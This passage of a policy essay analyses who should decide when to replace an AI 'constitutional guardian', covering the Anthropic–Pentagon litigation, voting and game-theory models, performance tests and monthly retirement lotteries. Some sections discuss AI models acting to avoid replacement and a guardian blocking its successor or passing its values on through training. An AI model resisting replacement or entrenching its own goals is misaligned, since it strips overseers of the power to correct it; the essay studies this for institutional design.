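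A separate dispute shows how a government might replace a model that refuses to do what it wants. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had tried to prevent the military from using Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the military wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier and its products from defence contracts.

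Two courts have since reached different results, because Hegseth had used two statutes. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and made the injunction permanent on 27 August. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports her finding that Trump's order and the designation under the first statute were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government.

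On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. The ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

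That result may change. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the government (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

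The appeals court's reasoning would worry anyone designing a guardian. The evidence against Anthropic included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The company had also said that a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that people would die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. It had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the company's motives did not matter.

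An AI guardian would have to refuse unconstitutional orders, and a government could call it unreliable each time it refused. The two judges were interpreting a law on government purchasing, and a constitution could give a guardian much stronger protection. Under Lin's ruling, though, an ordinary supplier has little protection against being replaced. She stopped the government from punishing Anthropic but accepted that the government was free to buy its AI from another company.

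### Six possible deciders

The table compares the candidates for control over a guardian's replacement, assuming that each could make the decision alone.

| Who decides | Could it wait for a friendly successor? | Could it block a needed replacement? | Who could hold it to account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes, and it could build one | Yes, by offering no successor | Customers, courts and the government |
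| The government of the day | It would rarely need to, since it could act at once | Yes, while it stayed in power | Voters, and any court independent of the guardian |
| A legislative supermajority | Yes, until it had enough votes | Yes, and so could a large minority | Voters, though each side could blame the other |
| An independent body | Yes, if most members wanted the same thing | Yes | Whoever appoints its members |
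| A performance test | No, but its authors could delay it or change the pass mark | Yes, if it measured the wrong thing | Nobody can hold a test to account, only its authors |
| The guardian | Yes, with no risk of dying first | Yes | Nobody, unless another body could overrule it |

### The developer and the holder of the weights

A developer's power over a guardian would depend on where the weights were. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because customers reached it through the company's own services and a few cloud platforms. It could not do the same with the Pentagon's copies of Claude. The government first claimed that Anthropic kept a hidden way into its models after delivering them, but later abandoned the claim, and Lin found it undisputed that the company had no such access. A country that ran the guardian on its own machines could similarly prevent the developer from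 switching it off.

Whoever decided when to replace a guardian would still depend on the developer for the next version. An appeals court majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would "manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing certain work. A company could hold back a new guardian until a friendlier government came to power, or say that no successor was ready. It would have less control over the timing if other companies could build a suitable model, though each would have its own preferences.

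Current models are replaced quickly, which suggests that commercial developers are more likely to replace a guardian too soon than too late. Developers also answer to governments. Anthropic disagreed with the June directive but obeyed it the same day. If a government can give a guardian's developer such orders, the developer's formal control may amount to control by the government.

### Two parties and one guardian

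Suppose the party in power can replace the guardian without the other party's consent, and each party does so when it takes office. From 1920 to 2016 the White House changed parties about once a decade, so American guardians would have served about ten years each, far less time than recent justices.

If each government chose its own guardian, the guardian's rulings would follow elections. Party A might pass a surveillance law that its guardian approved, and party B's guardian might strike it down a few years later. The guardian would restrain the opposition's past laws better than the current government's acts, although the party in power has far more opportunity to break the constitution.

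The parties might do better by leaving a neutral guardian in place. Say that a party values a term under its own guardian at 1, a term under its opponent's at 0 and a term under a neutral one at *n*. Let *w* be its chance of winning each later election, and let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it puts on the next term relative to the present one. If it breaks the truce, it gets its own guardian now, but from then on each winner installs its own. Keeping the neutral guardian pays if

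*n* > 1 − *d* × (1 − *w*)

If *n* is 0.7 and *d* is 0.9, a party that expects to win half of all elections compares 0.7 with 0.55 and leaves the guardian alone, while a party that expects to win 80 per cent compares 0.7 with 0.82 and replaces it. The truce therefore works best between evenly matched parties that care about the future. It is weakest when one party expects to dominate, which is also when the country most needs an independent guardian.

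The truce also depends on future leaders. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle is the "type shift problem", the paper's term for the possibility that a country's intentions can change when new leaders take office or current leaders change their aims. Party A may believe that party B's current leader would respect a neutral guardian but doubt that the next leader will.

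Now suppose both parties must agree before the guardian can be replaced. On a scale from liberal to conservative, party A is at −0.5, party B is at +0.5, and the guardian is at +0.2. Party A wants a successor further to the left and party B wants one further to the right, so they cannot agree on a replacement and the guardian stays. The same is true of any guardian that starts between the two parties, regardless of who wins elections.

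An ageing guardian could eventually become so out of date that both parties want to replace it. Suppose each would accept a move of 0.1 in the wrong direction to get a modern version. Party A would then accept a successor no further right than +0.3, and party B would accept one no further left than +0.1. Any position in that range would be acceptable to both, but they would still have to bargain over which to choose. If either held out too long, the old guardian would stay even though both preferred a new one.

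A two-thirds rule in the legislature has the same effect whenever neither party holds two-thirds of the seats. A party that won two-thirds just once could also install its own guardian, and the rule would protect that guardian after the party lost.

Reversing the default would not solve the problem. If the guardian's service ended unless both parties voted to renew it, either party could remove it by refusing. The office might then stay empty, as Scalia's seat did.

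It might work better to let one body end a guardian's service and another choose its successor. This would keep the separation that existed in 2026, when the Republican leaders who hoped to replace Samuel Alito controlled the appointment but could not create the vacancy. The body that ends the guardian's service would gain less from picking a convenient date, though it could still remove a guardian that was about to rule against it.

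### An independent body

A committee outside both parties could decide when to replace the guardian. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a similar body for national AI models, with Denmark as their example. Their "constitution" is the document that sets out the values a developer trains a model to follow, not a country's basic law. But they ask much the same questions, including who should have custody of the document and who has authority to change it.

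Beltoft and colleagues propose that citizens help draft and revise the document, and that a deliberative body review disputed provisions on a schedule. Where people still disagree after an informed discussion, the document records the minority's wording alongside the majority's. If one group's position is always in the minority, outsiders can take that as a sign that somebody has captured the process. A body in charge of a guardian could likewise publish the arguments for and against keeping it.

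They also simulated the process with artificial citizens. The document stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as well-intentioned members held three-quarters of the seats on the deliberative body. This suggests that an honest committee could resist many hostile proposals. The simulation does not show how to form such a committee, and parties that could not replace the guardian directly would have a strong reason to fight over its seats.

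If the committee's members served for life, they could time their own retirements strategically, as some judges do. Fixed terms would stop that, but the politicians who appoint the members could still gradually change the committee's majority. That majority could delay a review until a developer offered a model it liked, or keep finding that no replacement was necessary.

The committee's founders would also have to decide who may sit on it and what prompts a review before any legitimate process for doing so exists. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and conclude that designers should be open about their mandate. Every candidate for the role of decider faces the same difficulty, because somebody has to give the first decider its power.

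### A performance test

A country could agree in advance to replace the guardian if it failed a test. For example, examiners might give it 100 disputed cases each year and require it to agree with a panel of judges in at least 85. Suppose the guardian agrees with such panels 90 per cent of the time in the long run, and its result in one case does not affect its result in another. It would fail about 4 per cent of tests by chance, or one every 25 years on average. A guardian whose long-run rate was only 80 per cent would fail about 87 per cent of tests.

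The test is therefore good at catching a poor guardian, but only if nobody manipulates the questions. Suppose the examiners replaced half of the cases with easy ones that the poor guardian always got right, while it still got 80 per cent of the rest right. Its chance of failing would fall from 87 per cent to about 3 per cent. Examiners who disliked a good guardian could instead fill the test with the questions it found hardest. Either way, they could largely control when a vacancy arose without appearing to do so.

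A frozen guardian gives much the same answers every year, so a lasting fall in its score would mean that the questions or the expected answers had changed. They might have changed because the law did, which is a good reason to replace the guardian, or because a new government had appointed the panel.

Someone must also decide what counts as good performance on any test. The Pentagon treated Claude's refusals as evidence of risk, but someone who wanted protection from the government might count them as successes. Tests are more useful for finding narrow faults, such as changing a ruling when the parties' names change, because both sides can agree that this is wrong.

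### The guardian's own choice

The guardian could decide for itself when to leave, as judges do now. In Bustos and Jacobi's model, only the risk of a forced exit makes justices leave early. An ageless guardian could wait centuries for an ideal successor because it would not risk dying under the wrong government. In tests, AI models have sometimes acted to avoid replacement, so a guardian might not leave willingly.

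A guardian that cared only about the constitution might step down for a model that could protect the constitution better. But it would judge its successor by its own reading of the constitution, so if that reading was wrong, a successor with the right one would look worse to it.

MacAskill's scheme would give such a guardian a way to prevent its replacement. In his essay for Forethought, the military and police AIs would watch for and stop attempts to build enforcement machines that were not loyal to the constitution. Engineers who built a new guardian that interpreted the constitution differently might appear to be doing just that, and the old guardian would decide what loyalty required. It could therefore block its own replacement while sincerely believing that it was enforcing the law.

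Ordinary cases could have a similar effect. Kolt expects AI agents to help shape the rules that govern them. A guardian would do this whenever it ruled on how developers may train AI models, what data they may use or who may inspect the results.

### How a model could shape its successor

A guardian model with no say in when it is replaced could still shape its successor by helping to build it. A judge cannot shape a successor's mind in this way. Patell and Guest note that AI systems already help to develop later ones, and that some researchers expect them to do more of this work.

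An old guardian's views could pass to its successor through constitutional AI, a common training method. As Beltoft and colleagues describe it, an AI model criticises and revises answers according to a written set of principles, and AI feedback then replaces some or all of the ratings that people would otherwise give. If the old guardian did this work, its understanding of the principles would influence what the new one learned. It might also write the test cases, or notice some of its successor's flaws and miss others. This could happen without the old guardian intending it, because a model that misreads a clause will mark the same misreading as correct.

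How long the influence lasts depends on how strong it is. Suppose an old guardian's values determine a share *s* of its successor's values, and engineers who want something different determine the rest. After *n* replacements, a fraction *s*^*n* of the original difference between the guardian's values and the engineers' remains. If *s* is 25 per cent, less than 2 per cent of the difference remains after three replacements. If *s* is 90 per cent, 73 per cent remains after three, and removing half takes seven.

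Nobody knows how to measure *s*, and a model's share of the research work would be a poor substitute. A model that did only a small part of the work, such as choosing examples of good rulings, could affect its successor's values far more than one that wrote most of the code that makes training faster.

Patell and Guest examine a deliberate version of this influence. The United States could reassure its rivals by building AI systems that reliably refuse to help threaten another country's survival. But such a system might still help develop a successor that does not refuse. The first system would therefore have to refuse to help build a second unless the second had the same restriction and would require it of a third, so that every version passed on the rule.

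They think this would be extremely hard. Developers cannot yet make one model refuse reliably, let alone a long series of them. Outsiders would also struggle to confirm that the restriction was in place, because anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo some of its refusal training, and a government might have other models in secret.

An AI system that ensured every successor kept its goals could also be dangerous, because engineers could no longer change those goals if they discovered a mistake. Patell and Guest warn that the same technique could preserve badly chosen or malicious principles as easily as respect for other countries' sovereignty.

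A guardian that used this technique could veto the appointment of its successor by withholding help with research. Voters might have a legal right to replace it, and a government might be ready to carry out their decision, but if the guardian were the only model able to build an adequate successor, it could refuse. To prevent this, a country would need engineers and tools that could produce a successor without the guardian's help. It would have to keep them for as long as the guardian served, even if the guardian could do the same work faster and more cheaply.

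## Replacing a guardian at a random date

Anyone with the power to replace an AI guardian could wait for a convenient moment. A country could instead decide the date by lottery, making the guardian's departure as hard to time as a judge's death. This lottery is a hypothetical used for analysis. It most closely resembles randomly timed elections, which economists have modelled, and the draws that filled public offices in medieval Florence.

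### A monthly draw

On the first of each month, officials hold a public draw with a fixed chance, say 1 in 24, of retiring the guardian. If the draw retires it, a successor the country has already chosen takes over. Otherwise it serves another month and faces the same draw. The chance that it survives *n* draws is (23/24)^*n*, and its average service is 24 months.

| Time since the guardian took office | Chance that a draw has retired it | Chance that it is still serving |
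|---|---|---|
| Six months | 22.5% | 77.5% |
| One year | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Two years | 64.0% | 36.0% |
| Four years | 87.0% | 13.0% |
| Ten years | 99.4% | 0.6% |

Slightly more than half of guardians would be replaced within 17 months, but a few would serve long enough to pull the average up to two years. A country that wanted an average of ten years would set the monthly chance of replacement at 1 in 120.

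In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) explained this kind of draw to participants by describing a box of black and white balls. For the guardian, the box would hold 23 black balls and one white one. Each month an official draws a ball, and the guardian retires if it is white. A black ball goes back in the box, so the odds are the same every month. A guardian can therefore expect to serve two more years, whether it took office yesterday or ten years ago.

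In humans, by contrast, the risk of dying within a year rises with age. The lottery would be more like ageing if officials left each drawn black ball out of the box. The white ball would then have to appear by the 24th draw, so everyone could anticipate it.

Officials could instead pick a random date at the start and seal it in an envelope, but anyone who saw the date could plan around it. A monthly draw avoids this risk because no date is set in advance.

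### Why the successor has to come first

If the government chose a successor only after the draw, the party in power on the random date would still get a windfall, as Republicans did when Ruth Bader Ginsburg died in 2020.

Naming a reserve in advance does not help if the government can change the reserve later. Each new government would install its own on taking office, and there is an 87 per cent chance of at least one replacement during a four-year term. The choice of reserve therefore has to bind later governments.

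Once the reserve takes over, someone has to name a new reserve. If the government of the day does so immediately, chance still decides which party gets to choose, though that party benefits only when the new reserve becomes guardian. A country could avoid this by choosing reserves on a fixed calendar, whether or not a draw has just retired a guardian.

Florence did something similar in the fourteenth century, according to *Taming Chance*, by the political theorist Jon Elster (1987). About every three years, local bodies nominated several thousand candidates for the city government. A committee of 144 voted on each in secret, and the names of those who won two-thirds of the votes went into bags. Every two months, officials drew the next government from the bags. They used up the oldest bags first, so several usually existed at once, and nobody could easily trace a bad government to the committee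 that had approved it. Since no faction knew who would hold office next, none could bribe the next government in advance.

A country could likewise approve several model versions every few years and let the lottery decide both which one takes over and when. But the struggle for power would then move to the selection of candidates, as it did in Florence. The existing government had appointed most of the committee's members, and the city later filled nearly half the posts from separate bags of names that the oligarchy had chosen from its own members.

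The Florentine historian Leonardo Bruni complained that people took less care when approving candidates for an uncertain future date than when electing officials who would start at once. Engineers might test a reserve guardian less thoroughly for the same reason. The reserve could also be out of date before it took office, since commercial model versions stay in service for only about 14 months. The country could retest its reserves and reject any that failed, as long as the next approved version moved up and nobody could choose a new one.

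### A draw that anyone can check

Fair random draws often look suspicious. If each monthly draw has a 1 in 24 chance of retiring a guardian, there is about an 18 per cent chance that guardians will be retired in two consecutive months at least once in ten years. The party that liked the retired guardians would probably suspect cheating, so officials would need a way to prove that the draws were fair.

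Physical lotteries have sometimes failed to be random. In the 1940 draft lottery for American soldiers, the numbers ran from 1 to 9,000, but none of the first 2,400 drawn fell between 300 and 600. Elster quotes a calculation that chance would produce this less than once in 10^41 lotteries. The organisers had mixed the numbers badly, and the 1970 draft lottery had a similar fault.

People can also rig a draw. Elster retells the story of Darius, who agreed with his rivals that the Persian empire would go to the man whose horse neighed first at a certain place. Darius had already taken his horse there with a mare, so his horse neighed first.

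Modern cryptography lets rivals make a draw together without trusting each other. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Nobody can practically work backwards from the fingerprint to the text, or find a different text with the same fingerprint. The government, the opposition, a court and a university could use one as follows:

1. Each body secretly picks a whole number from 0 to 23, attaches a long string of random characters, and publishes the fingerprint of the two together.
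2. Once all four fingerprints are public, each body reveals its number and its string. Anyone can recompute the fingerprints to check that no body has changed its number.
3. Officials add up the four numbers. If the total divides exactly by 24, the guardian retires.

If the numbers are 17, 5, 22 and 4, the total is 48 and the guardian is replaced. As long as one body picks its number at random and keeps it secret until the others have committed to theirs, every remainder is equally likely, even if the other three conspire. Without the random characters, a spy could compute the fingerprints of all 24 possible numbers and see which one matched.

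The weak point is the last body to reveal its number, because it can work out the result before anyone else. If officials would add up only the other three numbers when it refused to reveal its own, it could choose between two results. A body that wanted the guardian gone could raise the chance of retirement from 4.2 to 8.2 per cent, and one that wanted the guardian to stay could lower it to 0.17 per cent. To prevent this, each body could give pieces of its number to several trustees, who would put the pieces together and publish the number if the body refused.

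### How people behave when they cannot foresee the end

A fixed term and a lottery both stop anyone from choosing a convenient date for replacing a guardian. The lottery's main advantage is that nobody can plan around the date. If a government knew that a friendlier guardian would take over in June, it could hold back a doubtful law until July.

Online auctions with a fixed deadline have a similar problem, because bidders wait until the last seconds to leave their rivals no time to respond. Bidding in a candle auction traditionally stopped when a candle went out. Füllbrunn and Sadrieh (2012), in *Sudden Termination Auctions*, tested a modern version that could end at any moment. It was much faster than an auction with a fixed deadline and equally efficient. *A comparison of Candle Auctions and Hard Close Auctions with Common Values* reports that, for goods worth the same to every bidder,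 the seller did better with a random end.

Such experiments are rare. When Parity, a company that works on the Polkadot blockchain, described its own experiment, it knew of only Füllbrunn and Sadrieh's. Polkadot had adopted random endings mainly because some bidders could see other people's bids in advance and react to them.

Games played over many rounds are a closer comparison, because a government and a guardian deal with each other repeatedly. Each may do better in the long run if both respect the constitution, but could gain for a while by cheating. Researchers study such situations with the prisoner's dilemma. *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments* (Normann and Wallace, 2004) used a version in which two players each earned 800 points a round if both cooperated and 350 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 1,000 and the other earned 50.

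If both players know which round is the last, each has a reason to defect in it, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same logic runs back to the first round. A random end breaks this chain. A player who defects gains 200 points now but loses 450 in every later round if the other player never cooperates again. Let *δ* be the chance that the game continues after each round. The expected number of later rounds is *δ* / (1 − *δ*), so cooperation can pay if

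450 × *δ* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 200

This is true whenever *δ* is at least 4/13, or about 0.31. With one round a month and a 1 in 24 chance that each round is the last, *δ* is about 0.96. A player could expect 23 more rounds, so defecting would gain them 200 points but lose them an average of 10,350.

Normann and Wallace had 80 students play in fixed pairs, with ten pairs under each of four rules for ending the game. One group knew that the game would last 22 rounds, and another knew only that it would last at least 22. In the other two, the game had a 1 in 6 or 5 in 6 chance of continuing after each round from the 22nd on. Over the first 22 rounds, students who knew when the game would end cooperated 41.8 per cent of the time, compared with 51.1 per cent for those who knew only the minimum length and 60.0 and 61.3 per cent for those whose game ended at random.

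These differences were not statistically significant, though a real effect could easily go undetected with ten pairs per group. The theory also predicted that cooperation could last only with the 5 in 6 chance, yet the two random groups behaved almost identically. The clearest result was that cooperation fell significantly in the last three rounds among students who knew the end was coming, with no comparable fall in the other groups.

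Other experiments have given conflicting results on whether a random end increases cooperation overall. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found that players cooperated more with a random end than with a fixed end of the same expected length, in the first round as well as the last. Bigoni and colleagues found the opposite in games lasting about 20 seconds, in which players could change their move six or seven times a second. Cooperation averaged 63.3 per cent with a fixed end and 52.3 per cent with a random one. In games of about a minute, whether the end was fixed or random made no clear difference.

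Bigoni and colleagues suggest that when games vary unpredictably in length, players take longer to learn which strategies work best. Governments and courts respond to each other over weeks or months, so Dal Bó's separate rounds are probably the better model. But governments might also take longer to learn how to work with guardians if some served three months and others five years.

The guardian's own behaviour might depend on how likely it is to be replaced. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments in which AI models played the prisoner's dilemma with different chances of the game ending each round. As that chance rose from 10 to 25 per cent, the rate at which Google's Gemini resumed cooperating after being exploited fell from 3.4 to 1.7 per cent. At 75 per cent, Gemini always defected. OpenAI's model became more forgiving between 10 and 25 per cent,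 so developers cannot assume that every model will react the same way. A guardian would decide many cases between monthly draws, so the chance that any one ruling was its last would be well below 10 per cent.

### When a lottery is justified

One of Elster's two main grounds for defending lotteries in public decisions is that people sometimes have no good reason to prefer any option, or finding the best one isn't worth the effort. In *When the lottery is fairer than rational choice*, an interview with Guénard and Landemore (2008), he explained why he had come to favour chance where deliberation is plainly impossible. The date of a guardian's routine replacement may be a suitable choice for a lottery, since there is seldom a strong reason to prefer March to May. But a guardian with a dangerous flaw should be replaced immediately.

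Elster's other argument is about incentives, and it can justify a lottery even when people could identify the best option. Officials who choose a date can choose one that benefits them, and if an impartial rule makes the date known in advance, others can exploit it. A draw on the spot avoids both problems and so, he writes, can be "superior both to discretionary decision and to predetermined selection".

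Elster applies this to elections. Governments that know the date of the next election may spend freely beforehand and cut back afterwards, a pattern called the political business cycle. *Random timing of elections and the political business cycle* (Ginsburgh and Michel, 1983) shows in a mathematical model that the cycle weakens if an election might come early, even if none does. But Elster warns that a government might then find it hard to plan, and might treat every quarter as its last before an election. The second danger is smaller for a guardian, which does not have to win votes, but planning would still be hard for the courts, lawyers and officials who have to adapt to each new guardian.

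Elster thinks lotteries prevent both the worst outcomes and the best ones. They suited Florence, where people distrusted each other and many officials would have abused a longer or more predictable term. He expects the uncertainty to do more harm than good in a mature political system whose officials have some public spirit. On that view, a country would need a guardian lottery most if it could not trust its politicians not to interfere with the guardian.

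### Early losses, long service and uneven luck

The lottery would retire more than a fifth of guardians within six months, however well they worked. This is wasteful, but less so than the early death of a good judge, because the country could keep a retired guardian's weights and return that version to the pool. If the same version kept coming back, though, the lottery would change very little.

Random replacement would also keep some bad guardians for years. The draw is no more likely to remove a faulty model than a sound one, and 13 per cent of faulty models would last more than four years if nobody intervened. The country would therefore need a separate way to remove a dangerous guardian, and a government could abuse that power to get rid of a guardian it disliked. Choosing the successor in advance also offers some protection against this, because a government that invented an emergency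 would get the next approved version, which it might dislike just as much.

Luck would still favour some governments over others. With a 1 in 24 chance of replacement each month, a four-year term has two replacements on average, but the number would vary almost as much as in the earlier example of Supreme Court vacancies arriving at random. Choosing reserves on a fixed schedule would give each government its fair share of choices, but the number of guardians taking office would still differ between governments. A fixed two-year term would give every four-year government exactly two replacements.

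A compromise is to guarantee each guardian 18 months in office and then give it a 1 in 6 chance of being retired each month. The average term would still be two years.

| | Fixed two-year term | 1 in 24 every month | 18 months, then 1 in 6 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced within six months | Never | 22.5% | Never |
| Serves more than three years | Never | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Serves more than four years | Never | 13.0% | 0.4% |
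| Four-year term with no replacement | Never | 13.0% | 0.1% |
| Can people foresee the date? | Yes, exactly | No | Only that it will not come in the first 18 months |

The compromise looks better than the pure lottery for most purposes. The students in Normann and Wallace's experiment behaved worse only near a known end, so most of the benefit of uncertainty may come from hiding the last few months. However, a government could rely on the guardian staying for its first year and a half, which would help if the government wanted to exploit a weakness in that version. If that were the main worry, the pure lottery would be safer. A fixed term is simpler than either and may be good enough where politicians can do little harm by waiting for a known date.

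All three depend on politicians leaving the rule alone. Elster points out that using a lottery is itself a deliberate choice. A government that liked the current guardian could declare an emergency and suspend the draws, or repeal the lottery. The lottery would therefore need the same protection as the rest of the constitution, and the guardian would be responsible for enforcing the rule that retires it.
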